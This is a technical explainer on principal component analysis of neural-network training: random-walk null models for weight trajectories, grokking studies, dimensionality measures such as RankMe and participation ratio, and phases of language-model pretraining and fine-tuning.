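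Smoothness over time is one cause of these waves. If measurements close together in time are similar, and the similarity depends only on how far apart they are, the table of similarities is nearly circulant and its eigenvectors are again waves. Smoothness in space has the same effect. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that PCA on ordinary images also produces waves.

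Small shifts in time are a separate cause. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains it with neurons that all produce the same bell-shaped response z(t), each with its own strength a and a small shift τ. A neuron's activity is then

a · z(t + τ) ≈ a · z(t) + aτ · z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of z. Without the shifts, one component would describe the whole population. With them, PCA needs a second component shaped like z′, which goes up and then down. Larger shifts bring in further derivatives with more ups and downs. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, note that such components can show patterns that no individual neuron has.

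Losses on individual tokens could easily have this form. Suppose a group of tokens follows the same S-shaped learning curve with slightly different timing, and let S(t) be the fraction of the drop in loss completed at time t. If the curve is logistic with steepness λ, its slope is λS(1 − S). When the recording is centred on the drop, the first component follows S and the second follows the slope. The second component therefore rises and then falls, even though every token's loss only falls, and plotting it against the first gives a parabola.

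Dyer and Kording conclude that PCA can show false structure and miss real structure. In one illustration, a single line drawn in the shape of a dinosaur has the same principal components as a plain cloud of points. More flexible methods can help, but they also produce false patterns. For example, jPCA, a variant designed to detect rotating activity, can find rotation where none exists. They write that any result of such a method fits a large family of possible realities.

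The illusion has a recognisable form, so it can sometimes be ruled out. *From Neurons to Neutrons* studied a network that learned properties of atomic nuclei and found that the leading components of its representations of proton numbers separated even numbers from odd. Smoothness can't easily explain this split, which separates each number from its immediate neighbours. Smoothness makes neighbours similar, so the leading components it produces are slow waves.

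### When a turning point does locate a stage

In the token example, the parabola turns where S = ½, so the turning point marks a real moment in training, halfway through the drop. That moment need not be near the middle of the run, because the drop may occupy only a small part of training. The first component measures progress through the transition.

A conjecture extends this idea to development in general. If a process has real stages, PCA may tend to make the first component such a "developmental clock". The second component would then reach its turning point near the midpoint of development, even when that is far from the middle of training, and later components would divide the process more finely. The pattern has appeared in a few systems, but the conjecture's author says the proof is incomplete. The conjecture also doesn't imply a sudden change at the midpoint.

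Refitting PCA to part of the run can help distinguish a turning point produced by a random walk from one caused by a single strong transition. The first moves to the middle of the new range, whereas the second should stay within the transition. Independent measurements, such as the loss on new tasks that Carroll and colleagues used, are even better for this.

### Weight paths during grokking

Several studies by Yongzhong Xu apply PCA to the weights of small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained models that lacked the usual feedforward layers to add up marked numbers in a sequence. Each attention matrix has 16,384 weights, but three or four components explained 90% of the variance in its path during training. Xu concludes that training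 collapses onto a low-dimensional "execution manifold".

Three or four is very few compared with 16,384, but a long random walk without drift needs only six components to reach 90%, and a walk of 1,000 steps with the 5% drift described above needs three. Xu also found that the number of dimensions was similar in every run while their orientation differed, as happens with random walks.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) compared training paths with random walks. Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, four of which led to grokking. The first component explained 68–83% of the variance in the paths of the attention weights (a later passage in the paper gives 70–94%). These values were 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline, which Xu takes as evidence that smoothness alone doesn't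 explain them.

The paper does not explain how it constructed the baseline, and measuring the gap in standard deviations exaggerates it. If steps are equally likely in every direction, the first component's share varies by only about 0.3 percentage points between simulated walks in 16,384 dimensions, so a difference of 3 points would count as ten standard deviations. Comparing the percentages directly, 68–83% against 61%, is more informative. The 5% drift would be enough to produce most of this range.

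Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and helps to bring about grokking. Xu's controls had no weight decay, and their first components also had moderately high shares of the variance. Weight decay itself causes drift, because it pulls the initial weights in a straight line towards zero. With Xu's settings it removes 0.1% of each weight per step, which would reduce the initial weights to about 5% of their size after 3,000 steps. A larger first component in the runs with weight decay might therefore partly reflect this shrinkage.

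In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that learned three tasks at once. The first component explained about 70–80% of the variance in runs without weight decay, which never generalised, and about 50–55% in runs that generalised. Xu attributes this to memorising following a simpler path. A dominant first component therefore does not reliably indicate generalisation.

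The multi-task study also used PCA without centring, so the first component includes the overall distance from the starting weights. This changes the baseline share for the first component to 8/π², or 81%, which is the value for a long random walk.

| Runs | Centred? | First component's share | Share for a random walk without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | yes | 68–83% | 61% |
| Two tasks, generalising | no | 55–77% | 81% |
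| Three tasks, generalising | no | 49–65% | 81% |
| Three tasks, no weight decay | no | 70–80% | 81% |

Compared with the right baseline, the multi-task paths spread over more directions than a random walk would. When Xu applied PCA to longer and longer portions of training, the first component's share fell from about 80% to 50–60%. A random walk in a bowl would behave similarly, with a share that starts near 81% and declines as the pull toward the bottom takes effect. The decline may still come from learning several tasks, as Xu suggests, but we can't tell from the shares alone.

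### Rebuilding a model from a few components

Xu also tested whether the leading components contain what the model has learned. Xu started from the initial weights, added only the part of the total weight change that lies along the first k components, and measured the resulting model's accuracy. In the multi-task study, 3 to 10 components brought every task above 90% accuracy.

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, extended the test to models with up to 2.2 million weights. Two to six components recovered 95% of the original accuracy, although some models needed more than 30 to recover 99%. When Xu instead kept only the 64 strongest singular directions of each weight matrix separately, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, depending on the model and the weight decay. These tests changed only the central layers and left the embeddings and output layers at their trained values. Xu calls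 the solutions "holographic" because the changes that matter are coordinated across all the matrices.

The contrast is real, but the small number of components is less significant than it seems. The total weight change is a single vector, so one direction, from the initial weights to the final ones, would be enough to rebuild the final model perfectly. PCA comes close to this by design because its data include the final checkpoint. With uncentred PCA of a random walk, five components recover 96% of the squared length of the total change. The components also don't compress the model. Each contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing five takes five times as much space as storing the model.

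More surprisingly, the model can fail when very little of the variance is left out. In the two-task runs, the components needed to pass 90% accuracy explained 99.2–99.9% of the variance. Making the total weight change 5% larger or smaller reduced accuracy to chance.

Directions outside the leading components can also matter during training. In one two-task run, Xu deleted a fraction of the part of each gradient that lay outside those components. Deleting 1% of that part delayed grokking by 29%, and with 10–25% deleted, the model did not grok within 50,000 steps. With 50% deleted, it did grok, after a delay of 163%. The result fits the idea that low-variance directions are necessary, but the grokking at 50% is hard to explain, and a single run is weak evidence.

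### What beating a random walk establishes

If the first component explains a much larger share of the variance than it would for a random walk, the weights kept moving in a consistent direction. Learning an algorithm could cause this, but so could memorising the training examples, weight decay or any other steady push.

Failing to beat the baseline is equally ambiguous, as the ResNet run shows. The outcome can also depend on model size. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into learned tokens for language models, compared each optimisation path with random walks that took steps of the same lengths, in shuffled order and random directions. For a model with 135 million weights, the paths needed 13.1 components on average to explain 99% of the variance, and the random walks needed 14.7, so the paths' low dimensionality was largely what adding up random steps would produce.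 For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the paths needed 82.8 components, 1.6 times the 51.3 needed for the random walks.

### Building a suitable null model

A null model should keep every ordinary feature of the data that could produce the pattern and remove only the feature the researcher wants to demonstrate. In an example from neuroscience, Michaels and colleagues simulated 200 neurons that each followed the velocity of a reaching arm with its own delay, and jPCA found strong rotations in the population. They also simulated neurons driven by real oscillators. Shuffling the reach directions separately for each neuron destroyed the rotations in both simulations, so a researcher who used only this test would have accepted both sets of rotations as real.

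The team then required the shuffled data to keep nearly the same covariance between neurons as the original data. The rotations caused by delays now remained after the shuffle (p = 0.71), which showed that they didn't depend on how activity was organised across reach directions. The rotations caused by oscillators did not remain (p < 0.001), and neither did those in recordings from monkeys' motor cortex.

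For trajectory PCA, a comparable procedure would be:

1. Choose the claim and its measure before looking at the plots. "The first component has a large share" and "the path turns at step 4,000" need different tests.

2. Simulate paths with the same number of checkpoints at the same training steps, then apply the same centring, scaling and smoothing to them. Centring alone moves the random-walk value from 81% to 61%.

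3. Keep the real step lengths. If the claim concerns timing, keep their order too, because updates usually shrink during training and this can shift a turning point. Shuffling the checkpoints themselves is a poor test, since it destroys all continuity and almost any smooth path will beat it.

4. Include the steady pushes that need no new algorithm, such as weight decay, momentum and a constant drift estimated from the run. For late training, add the pull of a bowl.

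5. For a table of losses, keep each example's own learning curve and shift its timing independently. If the real curves show a sharper joint change than the shifted ones, the examples probably did improve together.

6. Simulate the null many times and report its range next to the observed value, in the original units as well as in standard deviations.

7. Add an artificial stage of known size and timing to some of the simulated paths. If the analysis can't find it there, its failure to find one in the real run means little.

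## How many dimensions the activity occupies during training

Variance shares can also describe the activity inside a network at a single checkpoint. A researcher runs PCA on one layer's activations, uses the shares to calculate a single number for how many directions the activity occupies, and repeats this at every checkpoint. But there are several formulas for this number, and it sometimes rises under one formula while falling under another.

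### Four ways to count dimensions

Write pᵢ for the share of variance along component i, so that the shares add up to 1. The participation ratio is

PR = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

and RankMe is

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is larger when the shares are more even. If activity spreads equally over k directions, both measures equal k. They differ when the shares are uneven, because small shares become negligible when squared but still contribute to the entropy.

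Imagine a layer whose activity occupies two directions equally at one checkpoint. By the next, one direction has 75% of the variance and twenty-five weak directions have 1% each:

| Shares of variance | Participation ratio | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75, and twenty-five of 0.01 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

At the later checkpoint, the squared shares add up to 0.5625 + 0.0025 = 0.565, which gives a participation ratio of 1.8. The entropy is 0.216 + 1.151 = 1.367, and exp(1.367) is 3.9. The participation ratio would therefore show a slight compression, while RankMe would show that the dimensionality had nearly doubled. Both changes are real, because the leading direction became more dominant and a long tail of weak directions appeared. A plot of the eigenvalues would show both.

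Definitions also vary. The original RankMe, devised for image models, used shares of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. For variance shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives 1.89, while the version here gives 1.65, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

A third measure describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. In many trained networks they roughly follow a power law,

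λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

where i is the component's position in the ranking. A larger α means a steeper fall, with more of the variance in the leading components. Unlike RankMe, α does not depend on the width of the layer. With α = 1, a layer of 1,000 units has a RankMe of about 180 and a layer of 4,000 units has one of about 425. The exponent is only meaningful if the eigenvalues do follow a power law, and its value can depend on which components the researcher includes in the fit.

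All three measures count straight directions, so they can overstate the intrinsic dimension, which is how many numbers it takes to specify a point. Points on a circle vary equally along two components, so PR and RankMe are both 2. But the angle alone specifies a point on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. A curve that bends through twenty directions also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its RankMe could be close to 20.

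GRIDE estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its neighbours. For each point, it divides the distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbour by the distance to the k-th. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). The typical ratio is therefore about 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. GRIDE finds the d that best fits the ratios of all the points. Estimating a high d takes many points because the ratios for high dimensions differ so little.

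### Too few inputs and a few huge directions

Small samples make activity look lower-dimensional than it is. If the activity follows a Gaussian distribution and the n inputs are independent, the measured participation ratio is approximately given by

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/n

With 100 inputs, a true dimensionality of 20 is estimated as 17 and a true dimensionality of 200 as 67, so a tenfold increase during training would look like a fourfold one. RankMe also underestimates when there are too few inputs, and neither measure can exceed n − 1 on centred data from n inputs. Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so 10,000 tokens from twenty texts are equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 independent inputs.

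A single direction with very large variance can also make both measures low when many other directions are active. With 1,000 directions of variance 1 each, both measures give 1,000. Adding one direction with variance 1,000 lowers the participation ratio to 4 and RankMe to 63, although the original directions have not changed. Transformers are prone to this because the first position in a sequence often receives a large share of the attention and has unusually large activations. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) left the first position out of their measurements for this reason.

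### Collapse, expansion and compression

The most detailed record of dimensionality during language-model training comes from Li and colleagues. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They ran 15,000 sequences of web text through each checkpoint and computed RankMe and α from the last layer's activity at the final token. This activity can reflect the whole preceding text and directly determines the next prediction.

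RankMe fell quickly at first, during the "warmup" phase. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B produced highly repetitive text. Asked to continue a sentence about a drop of rain on dry earth, it called the earth "strong" dozens of times in a row. In the "entropy-seeking" phase that followed, RankMe grew two- to threefold and α fell. RankMe then fell and α rose in the "compression-seeking" phase. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and with other texts, sample sizes and sequence lengths. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and compression late in training.

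Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), an independent group, found the same expansion and compression in a smaller model. In *Logic Before Language*, they trained four versions of a model with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens. RankMe rose and then fell in all four, though the timing differed between layers. They don't describe an initial collapse, but they saved a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps, or about 0.4 billion tokens, so a brief collapse could have ended before the first checkpoint.

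Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model to connect these phases to what Pythia was learning. The ∞-gram model finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. On the questions they used, the run was at most five tokens long 89% of the time, so the ∞-gram model mostly captures short phrases. The similarity between how Pythia and the ∞-gram model ranked the probabilities of the answers rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

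Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, rose suddenly at about the time the similarity to the ∞-gram model levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases while their activity expands and learn to use longer contexts while it compresses.

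The ∞-gram comparison directly supports the claim about short phrases. The claim about long contexts depends on what TriviaQA measures. Trivia questions are usually short, and answering them takes stored facts as well as attention to the whole question. The scoring may also make the rise look more sudden, because a model with partial knowledge can eliminate wrong options on SciQ but gets no credit on TriviaQA until it produces the right answer.

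### A small model that expands and then compresses

Li and colleagues also looked for the simplest model that would reproduce the phases. Theirs has a linear layer that turns each input into d features, followed by a linear classifier that gives every class a score. Let f be the table of features, with one row per example, and W the classifier's weights. Let A contain the current errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct class. Under gradient descent with learning rate η,

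df/dt = −ηAWᵀ, dW/dt = −ηfᵀA

Each table changes in proportion to the other, as the two layers do in the solvable network of Saxe and colleagues. If f and W start out balanced (fᵀf = WWᵀ), they keep the same feature directions and the same strengths. The strength σᵢ of direction i then follows

dσᵢ/dt = η · gᵢ · σᵢ

where gᵢ is how hard the current errors push along that direction. Strong directions therefore tend to grow faster than weak ones. Early in training, frequent classes dominate the errors, so the model learns them first.

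In the simulation, the features of frequent classes separated first. The representation then expanded as predictions for those classes became more confident, and RankMe rose. When the rare classes began to separate, no unused directions remained, so the model encoded them along existing ones. The strongest direction strengthened the most, and RankMe fell.

The compression disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally frequent, and also when they gave the model three feature dimensions for four classes. Three are enough because adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. When they replaced the usual classification loss with squared error, RankMe rose and levelled off without the compression.

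Language models meet all three conditions. Some tokens are far more common than others, training uses the classification loss, and OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The small model therefore shows that these ordinary conditions are enough to produce expansion followed by compression, but not that they are the cause in a transformer. The small model has linear layers and inputs that are perpendicular to one another, so changing the features of one example doesn't affect the others. In a language model, learning from one sentence changes the activity for many others. A better test would be to train small transformers on text with more even token frequencies and see whether the compression disappears there too.

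### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The initial collapse coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, when the size of the training steps rises from near zero to its full value. The warm-up, rather than anything the model learns, could therefore be the cause.

The timing is weak evidence for this, because anything a network learns quickly will be learned during the warm-up. Suppose the collapse requires the equivalent of 250 steps at the full learning rate. If the rate climbs linearly over the first 2,000 steps, training up to step t is equivalent to t²/4,000 full-rate steps, which reaches 250 at step 1,000. The collapse would then happen halfway through the warm-up, even though the warm-up had only delayed it.

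An experiment by Roger and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained the same transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series such as hourly measurements, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on language. Both runs used a warm-up. From random weights, RankMe averaged over the 28 layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. From the pretrained weights, it declined gradually from about 50 to 27. So a warm-up is not enough to cause a collapse. The starting weights matter, and random ones spread activity over hundreds of directions before training begins.

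It remains unclear whether the collapse would be as deep without a learning-rate warm-up, because Li and colleagues used public checkpoints and couldn't vary the schedule. Runs that differ only in the length of the warm-up would show whether the schedule drives the collapse. If it does, doubling the warm-up should make the collapse last twice as long, and removing the warm-up should eliminate it. The schedule might also drive the later compression, since both model families lower their learning rate over most of training. However, the small linear model compresses at a constant learning rate, which suggests that a falling rate isn't necessary.

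### Correlation with capability and the direction-removal test

Across checkpoints in six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe (−0.62 to −0.89) and positively with α (0.54 to 0.84). Li and colleagues report very small p-values, but successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate. The negative relationship with RankMe also can't hold throughout training, because accuracy improved during the expansion, when RankMe was rising. The same RankMe value can occur during both the rise and the later fall, with different accuracy each time.

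Li and colleagues also intervened on the activity directly. They removed the 10 or 50 leading principal components from the representations and measured SciQ accuracy again. They then did the reverse, keeping only those components:

| Model | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 15.5% | 30.8% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
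| OLMo-2 1B | 19.9% | 32.6% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20.2% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 21.9% | 31.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 23.2% | 32.4% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 22.5% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 83.8% |

Removing the leading components never changed accuracy by more than about one percentage point. With only the ten leading components, the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on SciQ's four-option questions, and with fifty they scored only slightly above it. The fifty directions with the most variance are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task.

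Li and colleagues conclude that the models need the full spectrum of directions, which is more than the test shows. The models did well without the top fifty, so they don't need every direction. The test also doesn't show how many of the remaining directions matter, since it includes no intermediate cases such as keeping 500.

The result also complicates their account of compression, the phase in which variance concentrates in the leading directions while SciQ accuracy improves. If deleting those directions hardly affects accuracy, the model probably doesn't use the variance that accumulated there to answer the questions, so the concentration may not be what improves accuracy. The improvement could come from simultaneous changes in weaker directions, which barely affect RankMe.

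Changing the training data is another way to intervene. Cheng and colleagues trained one of their four models on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations before it saw any ordinary text. In the later part of training it had the lowest RankMe of the four, and it also had the best skills:

| First training stage | Mean accuracy on 17 simple language tasks | Relative drop after removing 40% of weights |
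|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Formal languages such as nested brackets | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The models had almost identical losses on held-out text, so RankMe revealed a difference that the loss did not. But the experiment changed the data, which may have improved the skills and lowered RankMe separately. To show that lower dimensionality itself helps, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the data fixed. The comparison also relies mainly on a single run per condition. In addition, the team kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with an extra first stage reached 80%, which puts the plain baseline at a disadvantage.

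Training settings can obscure the relationship further. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined 108 small models that differed in size, amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. It measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert the last layer's activity into a score for each token. The paper concludes that effective rank is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance on tasks. This result concerns weights rather than activity, but it shows why a correlation within one run, where the settings stay fixed, may not hold between runs.

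### Three phases measured against the human brain

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) also divide language-model training into three phases, but on different evidence. They studied three models with about 7 billion weights each: OLMo-2 7B, an earlier OLMo model, and the Japanese–English model LLM-jp. They used a fourth model, Amber, as a check.

They made three kinds of measurement at each checkpoint:

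- For brain prediction, they used brain scans of six people who watched 8.3 hours of films and television. They gave the models written descriptions of the scenes and fitted a linear map from a layer's activations to the activity at each point in the brain. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on held-out scenes.
- For probing, they tested how well the correct answers to multiple-choice questions predicted the activity of each unit. This reverses the usual direction, in which activity predicts the answer.
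- For benchmarks, they simply scored the models' answers to the questions.

They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations with GRIDE. OLMo-2 7B processes about 4.2 million tokens per training step, so one can convert their boundaries, which they give in tokens, into approximate steps:

| Training step (OLMo-2 7B) | Tokens | Brain prediction | Intrinsic dimension | Benchmark accuracy |
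|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240–2,400 | 1–10 billion | rises sharply | rises | rises sharply |
| 2,400–72,000 | 10–300 billion | falls | falls | stagnates |
| after 72,000 | over 300 billion | rises slightly | no longer follows brain prediction | rises sharply |

The early jump in benchmark accuracy probably has little to do with knowledge. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model that has only learned to reply with one of four letters goes from near zero to about 25% by guessing. Nakagi and colleagues also interpret the jump as the start of instruction following. The late rise is more meaningful because probing scores rise with it, which indicates that the units' activity had come to reflect the correct answers. The brain results appeared only in languages that the model had learned well, which is some evidence that these results reflect language learning rather than a general drift in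 the activations. However, the team focused on later layers partly because these changed most between checkpoints, and the phases would look less distinct if all layers were averaged.

These phases do not coincide with those of Li and colleagues. At step 1,000, or about 4 billion tokens, Li and colleagues place OLMo-2 7B in its initial collapse, while Nakagi and colleagues place it in a period of rising intrinsic dimension and rising benchmark scores. Li and colleagues don't give step numbers for their other boundaries, but the two sets of phases can't match at fixed token counts. Pythia went through collapse, expansion and compression in about 300 billion tokens of training, which is before the late rise in benchmark scores begins in the other models.

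The order of these phases varies less than their timing. LLM-jp has checkpoints from the first training step, and its intrinsic dimension started very high and dropped steeply within the first billion tokens. It then broadly followed how well the model predicted brain activity, which rose and later fell. This is also a collapse, an expansion and a compression, but the expansion started earlier.

The two groups recorded different activity and measured its dimension differently, which could explain the gap. Li and colleagues counted linear directions in the last layer, at the final token of web texts. Nakagi and colleagues estimated a nonlinear dimension from units inside an earlier layer, averaged over the tokens of scene descriptions. Computing both measures on the same recordings would show whether the choice of measure alone explains the difference in phases.

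Neither dimensionality nor brain prediction explains the late rise in benchmark accuracy. OLMo-2's activations changed considerably at the start of that period, as their low correlation with earlier checkpoints shows, but brain prediction changed little, and intrinsic dimension stopped tracking it.

### After pretraining: three methods and their effects on RankMe

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Li and colleagues followed RankMe through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights based on Llama 3.1:

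| Stage | What the model learns from | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers | rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | pairs of answers, one preferred to the other | rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | rewards for answers that a program can check | falls |

They connect the fall in RankMe during reinforcement learning to a loss of variety in the model's answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better on competition mathematics when given 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when given 256. This can happen if, for example, a model that solved each of two problems on 3% of its attempts learns to always solve one but never the other. With 16 attempts, the share of problems solved rises from 39% to 50%, but with 256 attempts it falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A model that always gives similar answers may well have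 lower-dimensional activity. But the evidence is a single sequence of stages in which RankMe and variety fell together, so it doesn't show that one caused the other.

The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is less direct. Li and colleagues fine-tuned many pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations and tested them on another. Longer pretraining lowered the loss on the first set, while the loss on the second levelled off or got slightly worse. They suggest that a higher RankMe makes models more sensitive to the particular fine-tuning data. However, the experiment varied the length of pretraining, which affects much more than RankMe.

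Fine-tuning on example data doesn't always raise dimensionality. When Roger and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen model on time series, average RankMe fell on time-series inputs and fell much further on ordinary text, from about 165 to 25. The model also got worse at predicting text, so here the drop in RankMe accompanied forgetting. In Li's pretraining runs, a falling RankMe accompanied better answers. Without a measure of performance, a fall in RankMe could mean either improvement or forgetting.

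The average also combined a rise in RankMe in the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 17th, with a fall in the early and late ones. Roger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reused the middle layers' existing abilities and removed directions unnecessary for forecasting. They studied only one model and one collection of time series.

The same experiment shows that two networks can represent the same thing with different numbers of dimensions. Both the pretrained and the randomly initialised model learned to track the phase of a sine wave, or how far through its cycle the wave is. Two principal components explained 72–73% of the variance in three representative layers of the randomly initialised model, but only 25–41% in the pretrained one, where the points formed more complicated loops. CKA scores between the two models were still 0.86 to 0.99 in a middle layer on simple waveforms, so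 they placed the inputs in similar positions relative to one another.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods by the features they add and remove, but doesn't measure dimensionality. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that finds a shared set of features for two models and estimates how strongly each model uses them. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were almost absent from the original model and suppressed many of the original ones. Reinforcement learning did much less of both. These results may explain why supervised fine-tuning raised RankMe in one study and lowered it in another, since the net effect depends on whether the new features occupy more directions than the lost ones. They offer less support for the idea that reinforcement learning compresses representations, because a model that keeps most of its features could still have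 a lower RankMe if their relative strengths changed.

Some researchers apply the same formulas to the weight changes to see whether fine-tuning altered a few directions or many. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) argues that these measurements need a comparison with noise. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 independent random numbers has a RankMe of about 607 and a participation ratio of about 500, both computed from its squared singular values. If a fine-tuning update consists of one meaningful direction and an equal amount of such noise, its RankMe is about 49 and its participation ratio about 4. Someone looking only at RankMe could conclude that fine-tuning had changed dozens of directions, when all but one came from noise.

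## Modular addition: comparing PCA with a known algorithm

The number of dimensions in a representation is hard to interpret when nobody knows what the network computes. For addition modulo a prime, researchers have worked out the network's computation in detail, so they can check which parts of it PCA recovers.

### The task and the delayed jump

Addition modulo P wraps around after P, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used P = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or neighbours.

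The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, called grokking, in 2022.

The delay depends on the training settings. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and with enough training pairs the training and test losses fell together. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) removed the delay with heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training. By their convention, a run counts as grokking if training and validation accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, and validation accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy.

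*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows how weight decay can cause a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, using a model with two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, which any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly moves the weights to about (0, 2), which fit the example but give 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions to about (1, 1), where the sum of their squares is smallest and the model adds correctly.

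Musat proves a general version for smooth networks, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay. Once the network has memorised its data, it stays close to zero loss and moves in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest. In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition, the updates matched this direction best during grokking. The proof explains the slow second stage, but it doesn't guarantee that the solution with the smallest weights will generalise. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number", and a model meant to learn that rule would end up at the wrong answer.

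A related explanation is that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops generalising when it trains further on too few examples.

### A circle in the embeddings

The network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of trainable values. The embeddings form a table with one row per number, and PCA can summarise this table at every checkpoint. (Xu's grokking studies instead applied PCA to the path of the weights.)

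Liu and colleagues applied PCA and t-SNE to the embeddings of a transformer with P = 53 and 256 values per embedding. Neither method revealed any structure while the network was memorising. When it generalised perfectly, the 53 numbers formed a circle in the first two principal components. The entropy of the embeddings' variance shares, and with it their effective dimensionality, rose until generalisation and then fell sharply. Liu and colleagues caution that no such method is guaranteed to find structure, so the early embeddings may have had structure that the plots didn't show.

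They also projected the untrained embeddings onto the final components and saw traces of the final pattern, which suggested that part of it existed from the start. This result needs a control because the embeddings in this transformer had no weight decay, so the final ones still contained the initial random values. Components fitted to the final embeddings partly fit those values too, and some trace would probably appear even if the initial values had no special structure.

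To explain why structure helps, Liu and colleagues analysed a simpler model of ordinary addition. It adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose the model has learned 6 + 8 = 14 but has never seen 5 + 9. If

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

then the decoder receives the same input for both pairs and answers 14 for both. Training creates such equalities. If two training pairs have the same answer, and the decoder gives each answer for only one input, their sums have to coincide. With enough of these constraints, the embeddings must lie on a line at equal intervals.

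The theory replaces the real loss with one that measures how far the training pairs are from satisfying these equalities. Deviations from the line then shrink independently, each as e^(−λt) with its own rate λ. Two rates are zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no equality. The next-smallest rate, λ₃, determines how long the slowest deviation lasts:

steps ≈ 1 / (λ₃η)

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. With λ₃ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this is 10,000 steps. After three such periods, about 5% of the slowest deviation remains, and in practice the embeddings took roughly that long to form a line. More training data raises λ₃ and shortens the wait. For the numbers 0 to 9, λ₃ is usually zero when the model trains on less than about 40% of the pairs, so it never generalises. Real training runs had a similar threshold and the same trend, but the predicted times were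 only roughly right.

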